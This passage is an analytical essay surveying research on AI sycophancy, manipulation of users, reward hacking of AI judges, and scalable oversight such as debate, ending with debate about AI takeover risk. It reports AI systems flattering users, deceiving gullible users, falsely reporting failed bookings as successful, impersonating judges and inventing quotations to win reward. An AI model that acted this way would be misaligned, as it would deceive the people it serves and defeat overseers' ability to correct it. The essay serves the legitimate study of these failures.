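Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks approval in ways its developers don't want, usually by agreeing with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

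To see whether ratings might be responsible, they had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each answer was, and used these to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. The effects were small, with no single feature changing the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

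A small preference can still have a large effect once a system optimises for it. Suppose that flattery raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a lead of

$$\ln\frac{0.56}{0.44}\approx 0.24$$

points. Suppose also that 10% of a starting model's answers flatter the user, and that they are otherwise as good as the rest. If the penalty for drifting has a weight of $\tau=0.1$, the best policy makes each flattering answer $e^{0.24/0.1}$, or about 11, times as likely relative to the others. Flattering answers then make up 55% of the total.

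Actual training had more mixed effects, probably because the reward model also rewarded other qualities. Sharma and colleagues tracked sycophancy while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning. The model became more likely to praise work that a user liked and to repeat a user's mistakes, but not every form of sycophancy increased. When they instead generated up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, some forms decreased.

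They also tested the reward model on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the user's mistake above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the truth, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. So the errors came partly from ignorance, and it was roughly predictable where they would occur.

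A better judge removed much of the sycophancy. The researchers told a model to flatter, generated 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions and kept the one the judge scored highest. About 75% of the selected answers were sycophantic when the judge was Claude 2's reward model, compared with about 25% when the judge always preferred the truth. Adding a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input also made the selected answers less sycophantic, without any new human ratings.

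### Did the ratings cause it?

Reinforcement learning can't be the only source of flattery, because Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined this in three families of open models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. Its three tests measured whether models gave up a correct answer under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, or gave excessive validation in personal advice.

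After instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Across all nine, the average change was about a quarter of a point. The largest rise after instruction tuning came from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which raised OLMo 3's rate of echoing opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%.

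Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 model versions from five families in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Before post-training, models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained version did. If the user named an alternative, most of these gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that even models trained only to predict text often gave way. Such models are hard to test in conversation because they may continue the text with invented questions, which may explain part of the disagreement.

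Sycophancy is therefore a weaker example of exploited raters than people often assume. A model can learn to agree with people by imitating polite answers, before anyone rates its own answers. Human approval could still have shaped those examples, because some may come from older models that people had rated. But RLHF rewarding flattery because raters like it explains only part of what these studies found.

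### Finding the users who can be fooled

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a more harmful kind of approval-seeking. They took a small open model that already had safety training and further trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models. Some users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal. Others wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage harmful plans and say failed bookings had succeeded.

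Most real people would not reward such advice, so the researchers ran a version where only 2% of the users seeking advice were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to identify these users from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Training would favour this because it earns the most approval. Suppose the 2% of users who are gullible reward only encouragement and the other 98% reward only sound advice. A model that always gives sound advice earns approval from 98% of users, one that always gives encouragement earns it from 2%, and one that can tell the two groups apart and responds accordingly earns it from everyone. The harm is also easy to miss. If the model misbehaves with every gullible user and nobody else, a reviewer has to read about 150 randomly chosen conversations to have a 95% chance of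 seeing at least one bad one.

The researchers had deliberately given the simulated users these weaknesses, so the errors were no surprise, but the attempts to fix the problem had less predictable results. Adding safety data to the training mix, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm. It improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had mostly failed to detect the manipulation even before the data was added. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, though, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to exploit the users' limited view in another way, by talking them out of travelling. For example, it raised doubts about the weather in New York.

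Developers who use paid raters have some protection against such exploitation. A model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can't target one rater's weaknesses and can only exploit errors that many raters share. This protection disappears when the raters are users, who may have told the model a lot about themselves.

The study shows that moderate optimisation can find exploitable errors, including ones that hurt people. It is poor evidence about where unlimited optimisation would lead, because the training method only reinforced what the model happened to try, and the model could do little except message simulated people. The model never had the option of a lethal plan that its raters would misjudge.

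### ChatGPT in April 2025

OpenAI soon had a similar problem with real users. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness at the request of somebody pretending to have an eating disorder.

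OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and did not say in its early assessment how much each change contributed. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

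The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. None of these measured sycophancy as a condition of release, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. A small group of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model.

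The A/B test was unlikely to catch this problem because it measured thumbs-up clicks, preferences between answers and how much people used the model, all of which relied on much the same judgement as the new training signal. The expert testers applied a different standard and noticed that something was off.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Afterwards it promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. The error was predictable, since Sharma and colleagues had published their analysis of preference data eighteen months earlier.

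It may be hard to stop raters from preferring flattery. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes experiments with 2,405 people, published in *Science* by a team led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky. A single conversation with a flattering model about a personal conflict made people up to 28% less willing to apologise or put things right, yet they preferred the flattering models. Using a more neutral tone or telling people that the advice came from an AI made no difference. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* quotes the researchers as saying, "The very feature that causes harm also drives engagement". A user who clicks thumbs-up after such a conversation is sincere, and the harm may fall on somebody else weeks later.

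### Has sycophancy decreased since then?

Some measurements show a large drop in sycophancy. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a table of benchmark results, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 14.5, compared with 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5 and 4 for the version that reasons before answering. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. A change in training may partly explain the improvement. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, cites a document that describes both the rollback and a training reward aimed at sycophancy. Anthropic also found sycophancy "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but had a reservation about "wet blanket" replies, which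 sound like the opposite fault.

Other studies found little or no progress across models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, so the newest generation scored roughly the same as the oldest. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), every model gave more considerations for the user's view than against it, and sycophancy showed no significant trend among models released since 2024. The *Science* study, as reported by The Decoder, tested 11 models, including GPT-5, on Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

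These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A model trained to stop praising bad ideas may still mention three points in favour of a user's plan and one against. Developers seem able to reduce the flattery they measure, at least in their own models, but a good deal of agreeableness seems to remain. None of these studies repeated Wen and colleagues' test of how often people with limited time approve wrong work, so they don't show whether that problem has got better or worse.

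AI judges can reward flattery too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model turn them into grading criteria. They then trained a small model on grades based on those criteria. Its rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than that of a model trained on criteria that played those values down. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others, so the outcome depended on what the developers asked the judge to reward.

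Information about the user can also make a model more sycophantic. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, while a long stretch of unrelated text slightly lowered it. OpenAI had also noticed that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse. A sycophancy test that gives the model no information about the user would miss this increase. It would also miss a model that flatters only the users it has learned it can please.

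## Can better oversight put the raters' errors out of reach?

The models that learned to mislead time-pressed raters did so far less when researchers rewarded them for actually being correct. But most of what people want from AI has no answer key, so developers would have to improve the raters' judgement instead. Methods that use AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided are called scalable oversight.

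### A rating process that improves with the system

Christiano partly agrees with item 20. In Agreement 14 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he says that people probably can't build and train on a reward function that they would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimise as hard as possible. He is most optimistic about approaches that use reinforcement learning only with a reward function that gets smarter alongside the AI.

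When a person reads an AI's list of an answer's mistakes before rating it, the rating tracks what the two of them conclude together rather than the person's judgement alone, and their joint conclusion should contain fewer errors. Item 20's conditional still holds, because the pair will get some things wrong and a perfect maximiser of their verdict would seek those cases out. But developers would never let a system fully maximise any one version of the verdict. They would keep improving the raters' tools, so that each new system faced raters whose remaining errors it couldn't reach.

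Better oversight has to make the raters' errors rarer at least as fast as the search widens, but it doesn't have to eliminate them. In the earlier example of hidden disasters, one plan in a million was a disaster that raters would prefer to any ordinary plan. A system that draws 100 plans and keeps the highest-rated one picks a disaster about once in 10,000 attempts, and a system that draws a million picks one 63% of the time. If by then raters are better equipped and only one plan in ten billion is a disaster they miss, the stronger system also picks one about once in 10,000 attempts.

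### Critics, assistants and debaters

The simplest form of help is an AI critic. One model writes an answer, another lists its flaws, and the rater checks those claims before giving a rating. This works if checking a claimed flaw is easier than finding it. Christiano thinks that in virtually all research and development, verifying work is much easier than producing it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious which effect is larger as models grow.

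Recursive assistance extends the idea to work too big for one person to check. Suppose a rater has to judge a 300-page safety report on a dam. They split the job into questions about the rock, the concrete and the calculations, and give each question to an AI assistant. The assistant splits its question again if necessary, until a person can check each piece. The rater combines the results into a rating, which helps train a better AI to serve as the assistant in the next round.

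*Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that neither recursive methods nor debate has a good way to combine correlated evidence. Suppose ten assistants are each right 80% of the time and all call a dam safe. If their errors are independent, a rater who started at even odds should now put the odds that the dam is safe at about a million to one. If all ten are copies that make the same mistakes, the odds are only four to one. Christiano also notes that the known methods mostly seem limited to questions people could answer if they had far more computing power, which may not always be enough.

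In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One AI writes the code, and the other, the critic, claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step. The critic disputes a step that relies on a software library, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge now has to check only the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

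### What the proofs assume about people

Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and proved that it lets a judge with little computing power decide problems far too complex to work through alone. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge correctly answers the small question at the end.

A dishonest debater can exploit the limits of real debaters' abilities. For example, the dishonest debater might claim that the product of two enormous primes has no factors, then divide the possible factors into ten ranges and claim that none of them contains one. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but neither can find a factor, so the honest debater doesn't know which range to challenge. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

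Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with it by no longer asking the opponent to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, argues for an answer, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely things are:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his own probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different answer from his earlier probability, Alice wins or loses an amount that depends on the size of the gap and on whether she bet in the right direction.
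4. Alice picks one subclaim and they repeat the process with it, for higher stakes.
5. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks, he is probably off by only ten percentage points, so she gains little by hiding the flaw.

The guarantee depends on a number $\rho$, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to its parts. If each subclaim has at most a small chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance $\rho\varepsilon$ of changing. For example, suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be flawed before the majority disappeared, so $\rho$ is 4. In a debate with $d$ levels of subclaims, an honest Alice who knows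 the answers and has a stable argument earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever Bob does. Against any strategy of Alice's, a Bob with somewhat more computing power can limit her average reward to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. Alice therefore does best by being right. Three of the coauthors found and fixed an error in an earlier version of the theorem, which had defined stability differently.

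The protocol also rejects true claims that have only fragile arguments. A mathematical proof is fragile because one false step ruins it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving such claims to software that checks proofs, and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

None of this corrects a mistaken judge. The theorem treats human judgement as an oracle and defines the right answer as whatever follows from the oracle's replies to the small questions. If people systematically misjudge those questions, a perfectly trained Alice gives the answer that follows from their misjudgements. Debate helps people reach the conclusions their own judgement implies, but item 20 is about errors in that judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems left to solve. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute's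 alignment team, likewise makes good human input a separate requirement.

### Errors that debate can tolerate

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI, 2025) proposes a way to cope with some of these errors. Asking more people the same question won't remove a systematic error, so the debate has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

Irving assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions and that nobody knows which ones. Bob may then choose any set of questions up to that fraction and change people's answers to them as he likes. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her argument holds however Bob changes the answers within that limit. A claim that rests on a single human judgement fails because Bob can change that judgement.

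A claim that rests on many judgements may also fail. One commenter pointed out that the questions relevant to a topic could be such a tiny fraction of all possible questions that Bob can rewrite every relevant one. The protocol would then be safe but useless for that topic.

The fraction also depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but skilled debaters could steer every debate into that 1%. Voudouris likewise notes in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots. A low error rate on everyday questions therefore doesn't guarantee a low one in debates. Developers can at least see which questions their trained debaters put to people. If larger or more expert teams can answer those questions better, comparing their answers with those of ordinary judges gives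 some idea of how often the judges are wrong.

If there is no better method, Irving suggests raising $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making useful progress, then lowering it a little. He admits this isn't a great option, since it bases the safety margin on what still allows useful progress rather than on how often people are wrong.

In practice, Bob can't write down a verdict on every possible question in advance. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins, and asking Cliff afresh about each question whether to reject people's reply. Developers would test Cliff on sample questions to check that he doesn't reject too many replies. But Cliff would need to have thought about a great deal beforehand, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid that.

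If Bob has limited computing power, he can use only sets of errors that have an efficient description. This restriction matters less than it seems, because item 20 is about errors that are "compactly describable". If a short rule covers the raters' mistakes, a capable Bob could find it and use it on their behalf. He can't handle errors that have no usable pattern or are too common for the limit. Developers who already know where the errors are can correct them with trusted ratings.

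Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. If seven jurors each have a 30% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 13% of the time. But a jury is more likely to be wrong than a single juror when most jurors are prone to the same mistake. On a question that would mislead each of them 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 71% of the time.

### Do people judge better with help?

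In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange produced by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half started with a false general belief about the topic.

Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy was about 50% after they talked to a single AI adviser, who argued for the truth in some sessions and for the falsehood in others. The debate made progress against a systematic error, but part of the gain may come from the low starting point. People who abandoned their beliefs and tossed a coin would also have risen to 50%, which is about half of the gain. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, gave 65.3%. Confidence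 was informative, since people who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time.

The debaters in that experiment had no training in how to win over judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) examined what such training might teach them. The researchers gave 369 people AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early fact that it kept returning to. These techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Ordinary rhetoric probably has a smaller effect, because the researchers had tested the manipulations beforehand and kept only those that swayed at least one AI judge, but training would also keep whatever sways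 judges.

Some earlier successes of oversight may not last. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed research that seemed to show the benefit of a simple form of oversight. They concluded that people probably did well partly because they knew things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so an experiment with a weak model can make a method look better than it will be with a strong one.

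### When the judge falls behind

Studies with human judges are too short to train a model against them, so researchers use weaker AI models as judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite judging whether its answers were right. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions included remarks impersonating the judge or another participant.

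The model then played both solver and critic, with the critic earning reward whenever the judge rejected the solution. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an automatic checker replaced the judge. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing, so developers who can't tell when to stop training would lose little by stopping late.

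The critic found ways to exploit the judge too. In early trials with no word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They limited critiques to 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake.

Weakening the judge sped up the exploitation. When the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited it to fewer than 50 words, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critique restored accuracy to nearly the level debate had reached with the normal judge. An extra round of AI help can therefore make up for some weakness in the judge, although by then both the solver and the critic were relying on capital letters and accusations.

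Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps, using five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic tasks. In three pairs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points with the critic's help. The critic had no effect in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat its claims instead of checking them. Some gap in ability between critic and judge is therefore useful, as long as the judge can still check the critic's claims.

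It may matter more how good the judge is than how far ahead the system is. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths problems against judges of different sizes. For a model with half a billion parameters and judges from the same family, the results were:

| Judge's size (parameters) | Wrong answers the judge accepted, before → after training | Model's accuracy, before → after |
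|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |

In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its model failed 3.5 times sooner, because it was the worse judge. But twelve combinations of judge and model are too few to separate the two explanations. In nearly all of them the judge was larger than the model it judged, so the experiment covers only the easier case.

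Other studies suggest that the best method depends on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that the weakest judge did 6.3% better when two AI advisers worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier research that compared oversight in four games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

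### One more overseer to fool

In the strawberry article on Arbital, Yudkowsky points out that the AI can also model an added overseer, User3. The same applies to a User4 or an AI critic. This is a sound argument that no number of overseers makes a rating process safe to maximise without limit, a point already conceded in Agreement 14. But it doesn't establish how much harder each overseer makes the AI's task.

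That depends on how much the overseers' errors overlap. Suppose each overseer misses 1% of harmful plans. If their errors are independent, three overseers together miss one in a million. But if one harmful plan in a thousand would fool every overseer, three together miss about one in a thousand, and using a hundred would not lower that rate much. A system that searches for plans that pass every check will mostly find ones that exploit these shared errors.

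Current AI judges overlap a lot. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best jury of three small models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 points better than the best single judge, because the top judges share most of their mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also blames correlated errors for the weakness of AI panels. A standard formula shows how nine votes can shrink to two. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $c$, averaging them reduces error only as much as

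$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

independent judges would. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, that comes to two.

Using a variety of models as judges helps somewhat. In the study by Carro and colleagues, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% for panels of seven judges drawn from different models, while panels of copies of one model did slightly worse after talking. But different models still learn from much the same human writing, and so do the people they assist. A critic that has learned a popular misconception won't correct a rater who shares it. UK AISI expects this problem in AI-generated safety research, because shared data and training make AI outputs more correlated than people's. It adds that optimisation concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

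And however wise critics and juries make the verdict, someone still has to protect the button.

### Errors that cost too much to exploit

The best answer to the regress is that the remaining errors need only be too hard for the system to find or use. One of the DeepMind researchers who commented on item 20 had this hope. Kenton and colleagues saw something like it when they instructed the solver to give wrong answers. During training the solver learned to ignore the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than misleading the judge.

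Yudkowsky expects AI systems to be very good at manipulating people by the time they are powerful enough to matter, which would make their debates worthless. Christiano replies that developers will train AI mainly for research and give it tools and many collaborators for that work, whereas a debater often has to manipulate the judge on its own. Research ability could therefore come before skill at manipulation. Christiano also doubts that the solver and critic would need to be trustworthy, because training can select critics that raise compelling objections. The critic trained by Kenton and colleagues fits this quite well. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack nearly everything with objections that convinced the judge, not all of which were true.

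Even if exploiting raters' errors takes too much search today, it may become feasible later. Suppose each generation of AI searches ten times as many plans as the last, while better oversight makes the raters' fatal errors five times rarer. A risk of one in 10,000 then doubles with each generation and reaches about 10% after ten. If the errors become twenty times rarer each time, the risk halves instead. The experiments so far compare a few judges at a single moment, so we can't tell from them which case we are in. The answer may also differ between kinds of error. Christiano warns that many bad actions have no recognisable consequences for years. Raters would have little to learn from in those cases, while the systems they oversee keep improving.

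## Can experiments settle the dispute before the limit is reached?

Researchers should be able to measure whether raters' errors are getting rarer faster than AI systems are getting better at finding them. Christiano and Yudkowsky have long disagreed about whether such measurements could settle anything in time.

In an undated exchange on Arbital, they discussed an AI told to paint all the cars pink. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* uses the same task to list other requirements for a safe AI, such as not acquiring resources it doesn't need and asking the user before it develops any new technology. Christiano wanted the AI to learn most of these requirements from people's judgements. If people reject plans with huge side effects, for example, the AI can learn to avoid them. Christiano argued that once researchers have turned the requirements into learning problems,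 it is an empirical question which ones are hard. Each thought the other was wrong about which ones those were, but Christiano hoped they could at least agree that the question was empirical.

Yudkowsky's main worry was that nobody could test his disagreement with Christiano "before the mission-critical stage". He imagined two ways an experiment might go. In the first, simple learning systems might misbehave. Christiano would say more predictive power would fix the problem, and Yudkowsky wouldn't be sure the world would last that long. In the second, a small model might learn the intended concept perfectly, and Yudkowsky would object that the test problems were the same as the training problems. Christiano would answer that a superhuman system could generalise across bigger differences, and Yudkowsky would reply that the experiment hadn't tested that key assumption.

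Testing current models is unlikely to settle the dispute, because the two views predict similar results. Suppose a current model has a 95% chance of passing some test on Christiano's view and a 90% chance on Yudkowsky's. If the model passes, an undecided reader's confidence in Christiano's view should rise from 50% to about 51%. A failure would raise their confidence in Yudkowsky's view to 67%, but failures are rare on both views. Something similar happened with the weak-to-strong results, which both sides cited.

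### What weaker systems can teach

In item 3 of the list hosted by MIRI, Yudkowsky accepts that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems first, but denies that they can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. He expects the earlier information to fall short because a highly intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacks, so some problems may not appear until late, and others may return after a first fix (items 12 and 13). His example is a system that behaves well to deceive its developers. Without other information, he guesses that about half of the problems would first appear after this one.

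Christiano's first disagreement in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* is that Yudkowsky conflates two claims. Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can't learn about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can build toy models of failures and study them with ordinary research methods. But developers can go ahead without solving the problem, and they have no one to tell them which analogies are right. Christiano thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions to handle, but doesn't make the science that much harder.

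They are closer than this makes them sound, because in item 13 Yudkowsky describes how early experiments could help. Researchers would have to foresee the later problems, make them appear early, and find solutions that still work when the real problems arrive, which he thinks sounds "possibly kinda hard".

Experiments have been fairly good at revealing problems caused by raters' errors in advance. Sharma and colleagues found the preference for flattery in human ratings well before GPT-4o's update, and Williams and colleagues made a small model manipulate gullible users. Attempts to fix these problems have been less successful. When Williams and colleagues filtered that model's training data, it learned another way to exploit users without becoming any more capable, so it's hard to be confident that a similar fix would still work after a large increase in capability.

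Yudkowsky's standard is also demanding because it covers every lethal problem. If there were twenty, and developers had an independent 95% chance of handling each, they would have only a 36% chance of handling them all. A method that dealt with many problems at once would improve those odds a lot.

Item 14 covers problems that may appear only when the danger is real, such as a system that sees a chance to kill and replace its programmers. The failure in item 20 is partly of this kind. Models already exploit raters' mistakes at safe levels of capability, and researchers can study that directly, but they can't safely offer a model a real lethal plan that its raters would approve. They must infer what it would do from milder cases.

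### How others have judged the argument

The eight researchers in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* were divided over item 13. One expected many problems to appear early and many others late, or differences in degree to become differences in kind. Another suggested looking for early examples of reward tampering, where a system interferes with the process that produces its reward. Item 14 was among the points the researchers agreed with most, though the two who commented on it thought people could create similar examples beforehand or usefully study the problem in safe settings. One researcher mostly disagreed with item 12 because it relies on a sudden jump in abilities, which they thought unlikely.

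Both comments on item 20 also accept its wording but question the consequences, since better oversight might contain or correct the errors. The survey can't show how many of the eight reject item 20's conclusion, because it asked for only one score per item. Its organisers later wished they had asked separately about the statement and what it implies for risk.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who doesn't work in AI safety, answers item 20 directly in *On AGI Ruin* (2022). Mowshowitz accepts most of the list but thinks this item makes a leap. Mowshowitz reads it as describing an AI that tells people whatever they will be happy to hear, even if the results would be quite bad. Such behaviour could kill everyone, but politicians behave this way too, and Mowshowitz thinks people would often survive errors of this size if they knew when not to rely on the AI.

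Mowshowitz even thinks such an AI would probably be good enough to stop others from building dangerous AI without killing a billion people, which is roughly the standard Yudkowsky sets. This assumes that a realistic team of people rates each answer separately, and that nobody has trained the AI to plan ahead for better ratings later. Those conditions remove most of the incentive to manipulate or replace the raters. But raters could still sincerely misjudge a plan, and a plan to stop every other dangerous AI might well be too complicated for them to check. Mowshowitz is right that it takes more argument to get from an AI that flatters people to one that kills them, but raters might miss a fatal flaw in such a plan.

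Mowshowitz is no more hopeful about experiments than Yudkowsky. Mowshowitz's summary of the list, which includes points Mowshowitz accepts, says that attempts that can't kill you don't tell you whether your solution works. But Mowshowitz also points out that deception isn't an advanced trick, since dogs and cats manage it, and that researchers could easily produce it in a safe system. The hard problems would be those that nobody is clever enough to think of. If deception comes early, Yudkowsky's guess in item 13 needs adjusting, because more than half of the problems would appear after deception does.

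Later reviewers say less about item 20, and Noosphere89's *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"* (2024) skips it, but the reply there to items 18 and 19 is still relevant. Noosphere89 thinks language and images can direct a system towards particular things in the world, and that developers can teach it human values before it knows how to fool anyone. In his strawberry story, Yudkowsky allows for good behaviour at that stage but predicts trouble afterwards, so they disagree about whether what the system learns early will last.

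A 2026 reassessment of the list accepts item 20 almost without comment. Its writer finds item 19 irritating, and imagines a critic who watches an AI build a vast solar collector in space and still asks whether it cares only about its sensory data. One commenter replied that the collector would be good evidence against the worry, because a system that cared only about its inputs would do something more like seizing control of them. The two views therefore predict different behaviour, but this test would have to wait for an AI capable of building such a collector.

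The same reassessment credits Christiano with better predictions about AI since 2022 and criticises Yudkowsky for rarely making any that could be tested soon. That is a fair reason to trust Christiano more about the near future, but it is weaker evidence about perfect maximisers, since nobody has observed one.

### From small harms to large ones

Christiano has since become much more alarmed. The November 2026 lectures published by Christiano and Wiblin open with a warning that AI systems are quite likely to seize control by late 2029. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, but calls this a subjective opinion because there is no quantitative model or set of similar past events to base a number on.

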